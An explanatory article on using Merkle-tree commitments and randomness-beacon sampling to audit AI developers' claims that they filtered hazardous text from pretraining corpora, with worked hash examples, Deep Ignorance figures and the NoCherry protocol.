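# Merkle commitments to pretraining corpora and random spot-check audits

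## How an audit of a committed corpus works

A Merkle commitment to a pretraining corpus is a short string of characters that an AI developer publishes to fix the exact contents of the corpus without revealing the text. If the developer later reveals some of the documents, anyone can check that they belonged to the committed corpus. In a random spot-check audit, an outside auditor draws documents at random from that corpus, reads them and judges whether the corpus fits the developer's description of it. Such an audit could test the claim, now made by AI developers, that they removed hazardous text, such as guidance on producing a pathogen, before training a model.

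In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across the corpus, the full collection of documents the developer has prepared. A document may be a web page, a scientific article or a file of code. Reflection AI, an American company, began with 245 billion raw web pages for its model Beam and had 97 billion left after dropping exact duplicates, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers then run filters, programs that score each document and remove some. The documents that pass form the kept set, and the others form the removed set.

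Most filters target spam and poor writing. A hazard filter targets dangerous knowledge, and developers use one because its protection is durable. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, but a person who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can often undo this with a little more training. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) describes Deep Ignorance, a set of experiments by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that filtering the pretraining data gives protection that is harder to remove. A developer's claim to have filtered its data therefore matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

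### What developers say about their filters

OpenAI made the claim in August 2025 in *gpt oss*, the model card (a public description of a model and its safety tests) for two open-weight models. It said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling is blunter than filtering. If a developer keeps a random half of a dataset, about half of the hazardous documents remain. OpenAI did not disclose how much text its filters removed.

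In an experiment on the same idea published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material in the company's pretraining data. They then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random-guessing baseline.

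In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had cut the hacking skills of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing data, but public accounts differ on which data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from its reinforcement-learning environments and from the "training corpus", which a reader could easily take to mean the pretraining corpus. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, places the removal later, in mid-training (further training on a narrower selection of text) and in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3. On Maier's reading, then, Moonshot made no claim about the pretraining corpus, which the new model inherits from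 Kimi K3.

Moonshot published scores from its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version trained without the cuts scored 90.5 percent, the released model 81 percent and K3 33.3 percent. The 9.5-point gap between the first two is evidence that the removal had an effect. As Maier points out, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because they can download the released model but have neither the uncut version nor the data.

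This kind of secrecy is normal. Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, told Goldman that the large companies withhold details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. On whether they filter, she said, "who knows if they do it". European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, researchers assessed five published summaries and failed only one, Microsoft's for its Phi model. But developers write these summaries themselves, and readers cannot open the documents they describe.

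The exception is a developer who publishes everything. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) released eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, the code that produced the corpus, and the training mixture for two models with 7 billion parameters each. Anyone can search that corpus for hazardous text. Publishing everything is less attractive to a company with licensed or proprietary data, and it is a poor way to handle the removed set because it would give the public a sorted collection of dangerous documents.

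As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have published a Merkle commitment to its pretraining corpus, though a small laboratory could have done so unnoticed. The public work so far is preliminary. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), researchers proposed Merkle trees for model transparency and released a library that lets publishers sign the models they upload. A signature proves who released a model file, but not what text the model was trained on. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated a system that uses a security chip to tie a hash of the training data to the finished weights, but only for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on an existing model.

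### Recall and precision in a corpus of 1,000 documents

An audit needs a measure of how well a filter worked, and a small example shows which measures matter. Suppose an unfiltered corpus holds 1,000 documents, and 20 of them meet the developer's hazard criteria, the rules for deciding that a document is hazardous. The base rate, the hazardous share of the unfiltered corpus, is 2 percent. The filter removes 30 documents, of which 16 are hazardous and 14 are harmless, such as a history of anthrax research or a page on laboratory safety.

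| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed set | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Kept set | 4 | 966 | 970 |
| Whole corpus | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Filter recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removed, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Filter precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, here 16 of 30, or about 53 percent. The safety claim is about recall, while precision indicates how much useful text was lost in filtering. A developer can always raise recall by removing more documents of every kind, but doing so tends to lower precision.

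The four leaked documents, meaning the hazardous ones that remain in the kept set, make up only 0.4 percent of it. That share is low partly because hazardous text was rare to begin with. A filter that removed nothing would leave a kept set that was only 2 percent hazardous. An auditor who reads only kept documents can estimate how much leaked but cannot calculate recall, which also depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught. The developer therefore has to commit to the removed set as well.

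### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but finding such a pair would take an infeasible amount of computing.

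This last property lets a hash serve as a commitment. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a document in January and shows the document to an auditor in June. The auditor hashes the document and compares the result with the published hash. If the developer has altered the text since January, the two hashes differ. The published hash does not reveal the document's text, but anyone who already has a copy of a web page can hash it and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it.

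With billions of documents, the developer combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each node hashes its two children, so that a single top hash, the root, fixes every document below it. The developer opens a document by revealing it along with the sibling hashes that connect it to the root. Some of this work is already routine. Reflection AI, for example, hashed every parsed page to find duplicates. It used MD5, which is unsuitable for a commitment because researchers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, but a developer could compute a stronger hash in the same pass.

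### The audit in order

The developer must first declare its hazard criteria, before anyone draws a sample, so that it can't tailor them to what the sample contains. Without declared criteria, a statement about filtering can mean many different things. In the introduction to its report on Beam, Reflection AI writes that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). According to the safety chapter, the company removed duplicates, personal data and material not safe for work, and plans to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. Both passages can be true because "harmful content" has no fixed meaning, but someone who read only the introduction might think the company had screened out weapons-related text.

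Next the developer runs the filter over the corpus and stores the removed documents instead of deleting them. It then commits to the kept and removed sets by publishing a Merkle root and a document count for each. The auditor needs the counts because the random draw will pick documents by their position in a numbered list. After committing, the developer trains on the kept set.

The sample must be drawn after the commitment, using random numbers from a source that neither party controls. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a randomness beacon, a public service that emits unpredictable values on a schedule, and selects the sample with a value published after the commitment.

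The developer then opens the documents that the draw selected. It may want to withhold a few for copyright or privacy reasons, but the auditor must count every selected document that stays unopened as hazardous. Otherwise the developer could withhold exactly the hazardous documents that leaked into the corpus. Opening documents from the removed set exposes the auditor to text that the developer judged too dangerous for a model, so it requires a vetted auditor and a secure room. This is also one reason to open only a sample and leave the rest sealed.

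The auditor grades each opened document against the declared criteria and counts the hazardous ones. This count gives an upper bound on the hazardous share of the kept set at a stated confidence level, such as 95 percent. The more documents the auditor reads, the tighter the bound can be.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When a developer announces that its committed corpus passed an audit, a listener might conclude that the corpus is fixed, that the sample was fair, that the kept set is clean, or that the developer trained the model on this set and nothing else. Each of these claims depends on different steps.

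The commitment alone shows that the corpus is fixed, and this evidence is as strong as the hash function, which is very strong. It is not evidence of the corpus's quality, because a developer can commit to a poor corpus just as securely as a good one.

Whether the sample is fair depends on how and when it is drawn. In the invented corpus, a developer who chose 50 of the 970 kept documents for the auditor could avoid the four leaked ones every time. A random draw of 50 would include at least one of them about 19 percent of the time, and a larger draw would be more likely to. Karamuk and colleagues describe this problem as cherry-picking, where an auditor cannot tell by looking at a sample whether someone selected it to hide flaws. Their guarantee covers only the committed data, so a sample can be fair even if the corpus is misleading.

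A finding that the kept set is clean depends on the criteria and on how the documents are opened and graded. The finding is statistical, and only an auditor who read all 970 documents could say that none of them was hazardous. Any weakness in the criteria also weakens the finding, since a kept set can be clean by rules that cover pathogens and still contain a good deal about nerve agents.

These steps provide almost no evidence that the developer trained the model on the committed set and nothing else. The developer in the example could commit to the 970 kept documents, train on all 1,000, and still pass the audit. Aguirre and Millet wrote in 2024 that a provider could present a false or partial training set and nobody could tell. Publishing the data does not solve this, because running the same training twice can yield different weights, so an outsider cannot simply repeat the run and compare.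 Committing before training helps a little, since it stops a developer from assembling a presentable corpus afterward. Stronger evidence has to come from records of the training run that an auditor can check against the weights, an approach researchers call Proof-of-Training-Data.

Even an honest developer rarely trains on each document in its corpus exactly once. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from a corpus of 13.7 trillion unique tokens. The run used the code 2.3 times on average and left out at least 29 percent of the multilingual web text. A leaked document in the code collection would therefore have been used more than twice on average, while one in the multilingual collection might not have been used at all. A commitment to the pretraining corpus also would not cover data added in later stages. For example, the security data that Moonshot removed from Kimi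 K3.1 Pro would have entered during mid-training and reinforcement learning.

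## A hash tree over the Deep Ignorance corpus

A developer who commits to a filtered corpus needs one tree for the documents it kept and another for those it removed. Companies rarely publish the size of either set. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post announcing its filtering experiments, model providers that report filtering do not disclose how much data they removed. The paper on those experiments does disclose this, so its corpus can serve as a worked example. The researchers released the corpus without a Merkle commitment, so the trees below are this reference's own calculations from the paper's figures.

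In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens, from a deduplicated version of DCLM, an English-language web corpus. The documents averaged about 1,220 tokens each. Their strong filter, which rejects documents that contain several terms from a list of biology keywords, removed 8.42 percent of the documents, or about 34.5 million, and kept about 375.4 million.

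Pretraining then continued on a second, smaller mixture, in a stage the researchers call annealing. This mixture had 89,061,637 documents and 50 billion tokens before filtering. Half the tokens came from DCLM pages that the first stage had not used, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, StackExchange and collections of instructions with answers. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered comparison model would do well on biology questions. The strong filter removed 9.36 percent of these documents.

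### A tree with four documents

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that gives a number from 0 to 996. The numbers 112, 205, 340 and 478 stand for the four documents. The hash of a document is the remainder when 59 times its number is divided by 997. The hash of a pair of nodes is the remainder when 31 times the left node plus 17 times the right node plus 1 is divided by 997.

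```
              23
           /      \
        697        607
       /   \      /   \
     626   131  120   286
      |     |    |     |
     112   205  340   478
```

The developer publishes the root, 23, and the document count, 4. Later an auditor asks for the third document. The developer opens it by revealing 340 and two sibling hashes, 286 and 697, and the auditor redoes the arithmetic:

1. The document 340 hashes to 120.
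2. The third leaf is a left child, so 286 goes on its right. 31 × 120 + 17 × 286 + 1 = 8,583, which leaves a remainder of 607.
3. That node is a right child, so 697 goes on its left. 31 × 697 + 17 × 607 + 1 = 31,927, which leaves a remainder of 23.

The result matches the published root. If the developer had changed the document to 341 after publishing, the same steps would have given 209.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash is insecure, because anyone can find two documents with the same hash. The documents 340 and 1,337 differ by 997, so both hash to 120, and a dishonest developer could open either one.

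The auditor also has to put each sibling on the correct side. Putting 286 on the left in step 2 would make the final result 648. IBM made this mistake in the sample code of *Merkle-enhanced training data audit process*, a patent on auditing language-model training data that it received in April 2026. The code always places the sibling on the right. In an ordinary tree, that check would accept the first document and reject every other genuine one.

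### The tree at full size

Each additional level doubles the number of documents a tree can hold. A tree with 28 levels above its leaves can hold 268 million documents, too few for the Deep Ignorance kept set, but one with 29 levels can hold 537 million, which is enough. An opening therefore needs at most 29 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 928 bytes. The sibling hashes for a sample of 1,000 documents would fit in a megabyte.

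| Set | Documents | Levels | Sibling hashes per opening | All leaf hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, unfiltered | 409,935,485 | 29 | 928 bytes | 13.1 GB |
| Pretraining, kept | about 375.4 million | 29 | 928 bytes | 12.0 GB |
| Pretraining, removed | about 34.5 million | 26 | 832 bytes | 1.1 GB |
| Annealing, unfiltered | 89,061,637 | 27 | 864 bytes | 2.8 GB |
| Annealing, kept | about 80.7 million | 27 | 864 bytes | 2.6 GB |
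| Annealing, removed | about 8.3 million | 23 | 736 bytes | 0.3 GB |

Storing the inner nodes as well roughly doubles the last column. The computation is also small. The pretraining text is around two terabytes, and one processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so hashing it would take about half an hour of core time plus the time to read the disks. By comparison, the researchers' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors.

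Document counts are rarely powers of two, so the developer needs a rule for uneven trees. One is in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. This rule splits the list of documents at the largest power of two below the count and repeats this within each part, so the count alone determines the tree's shape.

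A second reason to publish exact counts, besides the random draw, is that the count determines which positions exist in the tree and which path belongs to each. In the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, the parts of the annealing mixture add up to 88,961,637 documents, 100,000 fewer than the printed total. That discrepancy does little harm in a paper, but the developer would have to resolve it before publishing the root of a committed tree.

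### What goes into a leaf

A good leaf for this corpus would hash the document's text together with a tag that marks it as a leaf, a secret salt, and the document's position, source and filter score. Hashing the text alone has several weaknesses.

The text must be encoded as bytes in one agreed way. A computer can store the "ï" in "naïve" as a single character or as an "i" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes, so an honest developer could fail an audit after a software update. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training runs, computes its Merkle roots over a canonical serialization, a fixed way of writing the data as bytes. The serialization must also mark where each field ends. Otherwise, position 12 followed by the text "3 samples" would produce the same bytes as position 1 followed by "23 samples".

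The salt is a secret random string that stops outsiders from matching a document's hash to a public page, and the developer reveals it only when opening the document. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a proposal for auditing transport data, hashes a random value with each item so that a proof reveals nothing about the other items. Every opening gives the auditor the hash of a neighboring document, and without a salt the auditor could match that hash to a public DCLM page. In the removed set, a match would identify a page that the filter had flagged as dangerous. Each document needs its own salt, because the first opening would reveal a shared one and leave the other documents unprotected. The developer can derive the salts from one secret key and the document positions instead of storing another 12 GB.

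Position matters because the random draw selects documents by number. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for valuing datasets before sale, requires that nobody can open two different documents at the same position. The left and right turns in a document's path encode its position. The third document has index 2 when counting from zero, which is 10 in binary. Reading from the right, 0 means the document is a left child at the bottom, and 1 means its parent is a right child one level up. Working out the turns from the index protects an auditor from receiving the wrong document, which could happen if the auditor accepted the turns from the developer. Hashing the position into the leaf, as *OVIG* does, also guards against that error.

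The tag prevents a different substitution, in which inner nodes are passed off as documents. Without it, the four-document tree is also a valid two-document tree whose "documents" are the hash pairs (626, 131) and (120, 286). In a real tree, such a pair is 64 bytes of gibberish, which an auditor would grade as harmless. IETF prefixes the data in every leaf with the byte 0x00 and the data in every inner node with 0x01, so that neither can pass for the other.

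The source and filter score are included for the audit itself. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the strong filter's threshold, which is two or more keywords in one passage and apparently more than two in another. If each leaf contained its keyword count, an auditor could rerun the filter on the opened documents and see which rule the developer applied. The rerun is necessary because a commitment prevents later changes to a score but doesn't show that the score was correct. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which builds a similar tree over training data, claims only the integrity of the records, not the correctness of the training.

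### Leaves and quotas in verifiable fine-tuning

The closest published design for language models is in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). Each leaf hashes a prompt, its response, and metadata covering the source, license, policy tags and a hash of the preprocessing code. The code hash would suit a filtering claim because it identifies the exact version of the filter. The leaf formula includes no salt or position. It also shows no separator between prompt and response, so an implementation that followed it literally would give the same leaf if someone moved the prompt's last sentence to the start of the response. The developer publishes the dataset root before training, along with the hash of a manifest that sets out the data and training rules. A developer making a hazard claim could commit to its written criteria in the same way.

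Akgül and colleagues also count how often training uses each category of data. The developer sorts examples into bins, such as medical or general text, and declares a ceiling for each bin per epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The condition is

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ,

where eₜ marks the examples used at training step t, M assigns examples to bins, γ lists the ceilings, and the sum runs over the steps of one epoch. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, that the totals stayed within the ceilings.

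Giving hazardous documents their own bin, with a ceiling of zero, would turn a filtering claim into a rule about the training run. But the developer assigns documents to bins, and a hazardous page in the "general" bin would pass, so an auditor would still have to read a sample. Proving time is the other obstacle. The researchers tested the system on mixtures of up to 200,000 examples, training only a small add-on to an existing model, and each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The Deep Ignorance pretraining stage had 119,209 steps, used batches about 32 times as large, and updated every parameter.

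### Choices that change what the root covers

Two developers with the same documents can publish different roots, and the strength of the claim a root supports depends largely on whether its leaves hold text or tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, using about 244 million sequences in the first stage. A tree over these sequences would match what the training code read. It would be harder to audit, because an average document fills only 60 percent of a sequence, so an auditor might open a sequence and find the end of one page and the start of another. A tree over text is easier to grade and does not depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The developer can publish both roots with the tokenizer and the packing rule, so that an auditor can convert opened documents to tokens and look for them in the sequences.

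*Training Witnesses* (2026), a design for recording training runs, makes such matching easier by pairing a secure hash with a rolling hash. A rolling hash treats a sequence as one very large number and keeps a remainder, much as the toy hash does. A checker can compute the fingerprint of any stretch of text from the fingerprints of everything up to its start and everything up to its end, and so can test a fragment without the whole document. The secure hash is needed because remainders are easy to forge.

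Duplicates can skew a random sample. If a developer listed every harmless document ten times and every hazardous one once, the hazardous share of the kept set would fall to about a tenth of its original value without any hazardous text being removed. Salted leaves would hide the copies, since each copy has its own salt. The developer should therefore state whether the tree contains duplicates, and the auditor needs a way to check.

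Repeated passes over the data add training without adding leaves to the tree. The filtered Deep Ignorance models trained for slightly more than one epoch to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, the first stage used about 9 percent of the kept text twice. The share may be higher because long documents are more likely to contain several keywords. A root over the kept set would be the same whether training used a leaked document once or fifty times.

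The order of the data also changes the root. Order doesn't matter for a hazard claim, but it matters to anyone checking a training run because it affects the final weights. *OVIG* therefore fixes the order in the root and has the developer declare the batch size and other training rules beforehand, so that checkers can reconstruct the sequence of batches. Other protocols derive the training order from the dataset's hash.

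The annealing mixture needs its own commitment or a place in the main tree. If a developer committed only to the first 375.4 million documents, the commitment would not cover about 80.7 million others, drawn from a mixture that the filter had flagged more often. If the developer adds them to the end of the same tree, it can prove that the earlier leaves did not change. In the toy example, a fifth document, 60, has the leaf 549. The new root is 77, the hash of the old root (23) and 549. An auditor who knows both roots needs only 549 to confirm that the first four documents are unchanged.

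The IETF calls this a consistency proof. For the combined Deep Ignorance tree of about 456 million documents, it would need at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The same method covers data that a developer adds partway through a run. The proof does not show whether the new documents are hazardous, so the auditor has to sample them separately.

All of this assumes that everyone has the same root. The IETF warns that a dishonest log can show different versions of itself to different users, and a developer could likewise give two auditors different roots. Publishing the root in a public, append-only record prevents this. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a study of attacks on the training data of a vehicle-sound classifier, recommends such a record and also has the training program recompute the root before it loads any data. That check protects an honest trainer from someone who tampers with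 the files, but it offers no protection from a dishonest developer, who controls the program.

### A root for the removed set

Calculating recall requires the removed documents themselves, not just their number. A developer that had published only the count, 34.5 million, could rebuild the removed set after learning how the audit would work and fill it with obviously dangerous pages, each of which would count as a success for the filter. Publishing a root before the audit prevents this.

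Padding before the commitment is harder to stop. A developer could collect a million dangerous documents that were never in its corpus and list them as removed. To rule this out, the developer would also have to commit to the unfiltered corpus before running the filter. An auditor could then draw a position in the unfiltered tree and require the developer to open the same document in either the kept tree or the removed tree. A draw of 1,000 documents from the Deep Ignorance corpus would include about 84 that the strong filter removed. If the developer could not open a document in either tree, its account would be incomplete.

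Deep Ignorance is unusual because outsiders can do much of this work themselves. EleutherAI's public *Deep Ignorance* collection of models and data includes both unfiltered mixtures but not the filtered or removed sets. The researchers also released their filtering code, so someone could rerun it, rebuild the two missing sets and compute their roots. An outside auditor can't do this when a company keeps its corpus private.

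Separate trees for the kept and removed sets also let the auditor read as many removed documents as it needs, and let the developer restrict the tree of removed documents to vetted readers. The two counts do not always add up to the original total, because removed documents may be replaced. In one version of the experiment, a weaker filter removed 4.96 percent of the annealing documents, and the researchers replaced them with others to keep the share of scientific text similar. The developer would have to record where such replacements came from.

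### Proving that a document is absent

An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a document is in the corpus, but not that it is missing. IBM's patent *Merkle-enhanced training data audit process* mistakenly treats a failed check as evidence that the data is not in the dataset. A developer could make any check fail by sending the wrong sibling hashes. The patent also treats a successful check as verification that a document informed a model's answer, although the check shows only that the document is in the dataset.

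Sorting the leaves lets the developer prove that a document is not in the tree. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes the method, in which the prover opens the two neighboring records that the missing one would fall between. The sorted hashes of the four toy documents are 120, 131, 286 and 626. Suppose an auditor asks about document 210, whose hash is 426. The developer opens the third and fourth leaves, 286 and 626. They are adjacent and 426 lies between them, so document 210 is not in the tree. For the Deep Ignorance kept set, two full openings would take 1,856 bytes of sibling hashes.

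An auditor could use these proofs to check that the kept and removed sets do not overlap. For each removed document it opens, it would ask for proof that the same text is absent from the kept tree. Sorting by text also places exact duplicates next to each other, so the auditor could detect heavy padding by sampling neighboring leaves.

Sorting conflicts with the secret salt, however. The auditor has to know where a document would fall in the order, and it can work that out only if the sorting key depends on the text alone, but then outsiders could again guess at the neighbors. One remedy is for the developer to compute the sorting key for the auditor with a verifiable random function, a keyed hash whose owner can prove that an output is correct. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) sketches another approach, a zero-knowledge proof of absence that would hide the size and structure of the dataset.

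The proof also requires all the leaves to be in order. If a developer put one leaf in the wrong place, it could prove to one auditor that the document was present and to another that it was absent. A sparse Merkle tree prevents this by giving every possible hash its own fixed place, so the developer proves absence by opening that place and showing that it is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses such trees in clinical research to prove both inclusion and exclusion. With SHA-256 the tree has 256 levels, but almost all of its branches are empty, and anyone can calculate the hashes of empty branches in advance.

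Neither kind of tree can show that it contains every document the developer used. The auditor can draw documents from the main tree and look for them in the sorted one, but if the sorted tree lacked one document, a draw of 1,000 from the 375.4 million would have about one chance in 375,000 of including it.

The most serious weakness is that these proofs apply only to an exact sequence of bytes. Document 205 is in the toy tree. Document 206, which represents the same page with one character changed, hashes to 190, between 131 and 286. The developer can therefore correctly prove that 206 is absent even though 205 is present. This could happen by accident, because web pages exist in many slightly different copies. Sorting by a simplified version of the text that ignores capitalization, punctuation and spacing would catch trivial differences but miss a one-letter change.

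*MerkleSpeech* (2026) addresses the same problem in audio. It treats file hashes as fragile and builds its tree from perceptual fingerprints, which describe how a short stretch of speech sounds and are meant to survive small changes to the file. A text version could use fingerprints of overlapping word sequences, which near-copies largely share. These fingerprints are less secure than SHA-256, though, and a developer could reword a page until its fingerprint no longer matched.

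## NoCherry: drawing a sample the developer cannot choose

A Merkle root does not settle who chooses the documents the auditor reads. If the developer chooses, it could avoid the leaked ones. If the auditor chooses, outsiders have to trust that the auditor did not collude with the developer, because they cannot verify afterward how the sample was drawn. A developer that learns the selection before committing can also replace exactly those documents and leave the rest unchanged.

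NoCherry, a protocol that Karamuk and colleagues at Forest AI published in November 2026, lets neither party choose which documents are sampled. The developer registers its commitment with several independent servers, and a random number generated afterward determines the sample. The researchers designed the protocol for owners of private AI benchmarks, who need to show that their test questions are sound without publishing them all. They mention training-data provenance as another use but did not try the protocol on a corpus.

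### Lotteries, dice and beacons

The idea predates AI audits. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force can draw ten committee members each year from around 100 volunteers. The organizer publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the names of future public lotteries, and a formula for turning the lottery results into positions on the list. The formula hashes the winning numbers together with a counter, divides the hash by the number of names left, and uses the remainder to pick a name. After the lotteries, anyone can repeat the calculation to check the selection.

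Eastlake insisted that nobody change the list after publication, because adding or deleting one name can change every selection. Even honest corrections are a problem because a person who notices an error might report it or keep quiet depending on whom the draw picked, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains in a discussion of random tax audits. A developer that finds a bug in its corpus after the draw could make the same choice.

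Election officials draw paper ballots in a similar way to check machine counts. The Colorado Department of State has run such audits in every election since 2017. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county uploads a hashed ballot manifest, a list of how it has stored its ballots, on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits seed a random number generator based on SHA-256, which picks the ballots. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Texas began its first audit of this kind in November 2026 with a roll of 20 ten-sided dice. Dice are easy to understand, but Cordero and co-authors reported in a 2006 talk that some election officials were wary of them because people associate dice with gambling.

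A randomness beacon does the same job without a public meeting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that emits 512 random bits about once a minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped motivate the project by pointing out that public randomness could help audit voting machines. A beacon also protects honest auditors from plausible accusations that they biased the selection.

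NoCherry avoids having to trust a single beacon operator by using quicknet, a beacon from the drand project that emits a value every three seconds. A group of operators called the League of Entropy runs it jointly, and drand (2023) counted 23 nodes at launch. More than half of the nodes must cooperate to produce each value, so in a network of 23, at least 12 would have to conspire to predict one early. Each round also has only one valid value, so the operators cannot try several and publish the one they prefer. Karamuk and colleagues rule out the random numbers that the Ethereum blockchain produces, because the participants who contribute last can bias them. Eastlake warned in 2004 that anyone with even limited influence over the last of several random sources could work out which result to aim for.

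### From commitment to receipt

The developer begins by hashing each document with a secret salt:

c = SHA-256(tag ‖ salt ‖ SHA-256(document))

The symbol ‖ means joining strings end to end, and the tag is a fixed label that separates these hashes from others in the protocol. The developer puts the results in an ordered list, adds the number of documents, the share of them it will open and a name for the audit, and signs the whole file. The hash of this signed content, called the commitment hash, identifies the commitment on every server. The servers never receive the unopened documents.

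Each server records when the commitment arrives, but the servers do not communicate with one another. If each one used the next beacon value after arrival, a commitment that reached one server just before a new value and another just after it would get two different samples. The developer could then show whichever looked better. To prevent this, the developer writes an anchor round, the number of the beacon round current at signing, into the signed commitment. Every server draws the sample using the beacon value from two rounds after the anchor.

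Suppose round 100 comes out at noon and the developer signs one second later, with 100 as the anchor. Round 102, due six seconds after noon, will determine the sample. The servers allow one second for inaccurate clocks, so they accept the commitment until five seconds after noon. A server that receives it later must refuse it, because moving on to round 103 would bring back the problem of two samples. Depending on when it signs, the developer has two to five seconds to reach every server.

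Once round 102 is out, each server computes the selection and signs a receipt containing the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected documents. The developer opens those documents by revealing each one with its salt. The auditor then checks the signatures, confirms that the commitment arrived before round 102, recomputes the selection and hashes the opened documents. The auditor can do all of this even if the servers have shut down.

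In a hazard audit, the public could not see the opened documents, at least not those from the removed set. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor about the openings and the grading, but they could check the draw themselves by using the commitment and the beacon value to work out which documents the developer had to open.

The arrival time is the weakest part of this evidence. A dishonest server could backdate a commitment that the developer made after seeing the beacon value. The auditor therefore chooses a set of servers in advance and demands a receipt from each, so that backdating would require all of them to collude. Karamuk and colleagues assume that at least one server is honest, suggest an outside timestamping service as a further safeguard, and describe their security arguments as sketches rather than proofs.

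### Two ways to select documents

The protocol has two selection modes. Batch mode opens a fixed number of documents. With n documents and a reveal rate p, it selects m = pn of them, rounded up. A keyed hash called HMAC combines the beacon value with the commitment hash to make a seed, and the seed drives a shuffle of the list that stops after m documents. Any change to the commitment therefore changes the sample. If k of the documents are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

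P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m documents from n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every bad document.

Per-item mode decides on each document separately. The same keyed hash turns the beacon value, the commitment hash and the document's salted hash into a number v between 0 and 2⁶⁴, and the beacon selects the document if v is less than p × 2⁶⁴. The number of selected documents varies from draw to draw, and the chance of selecting at least one bad document is

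P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The two modes give nearly the same chance of selecting a bad document when bad documents are a small share of the total. But with 100 documents, 50 of them bad, and a reveal rate of 1 percent, batch mode opens exactly one document and has a 0.5 chance of selecting a bad one. Per-item mode opens nothing in about 37 percent of draws, and its chance of selecting a bad document is 0.395.

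At a reveal rate of 10 percent, the probability that the draw includes at least one bad item is above 0.99 if the corpus contains fifty, but only 0.10 if it contains one. Random audits are therefore better at exposing widespread problems than isolated ones. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes a bad document on reading it, which for hazardous text depends on the declared criteria.

### Hidden attempts and the name rule

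A developer can defeat a fair draw by repeating it. It could commit to the same documents five times, changing a salt or the order each time, then register all five commitments and show the auditor only the receipt with the cleanest sample. Karamuk and colleagues point to a similar attack in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), in which an organization redraws its random values until it likes the result. If one draw catches the developer with probability P, then g hidden draws let it escape with probability 1 − Pᵍ, because it fails only if every draw catches it.

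The table applies this to 1,000 documents with a reveal rate of 10 percent in batch mode.

| Bad documents | Chance of escaping one draw | Chance of escaping with five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | more than 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

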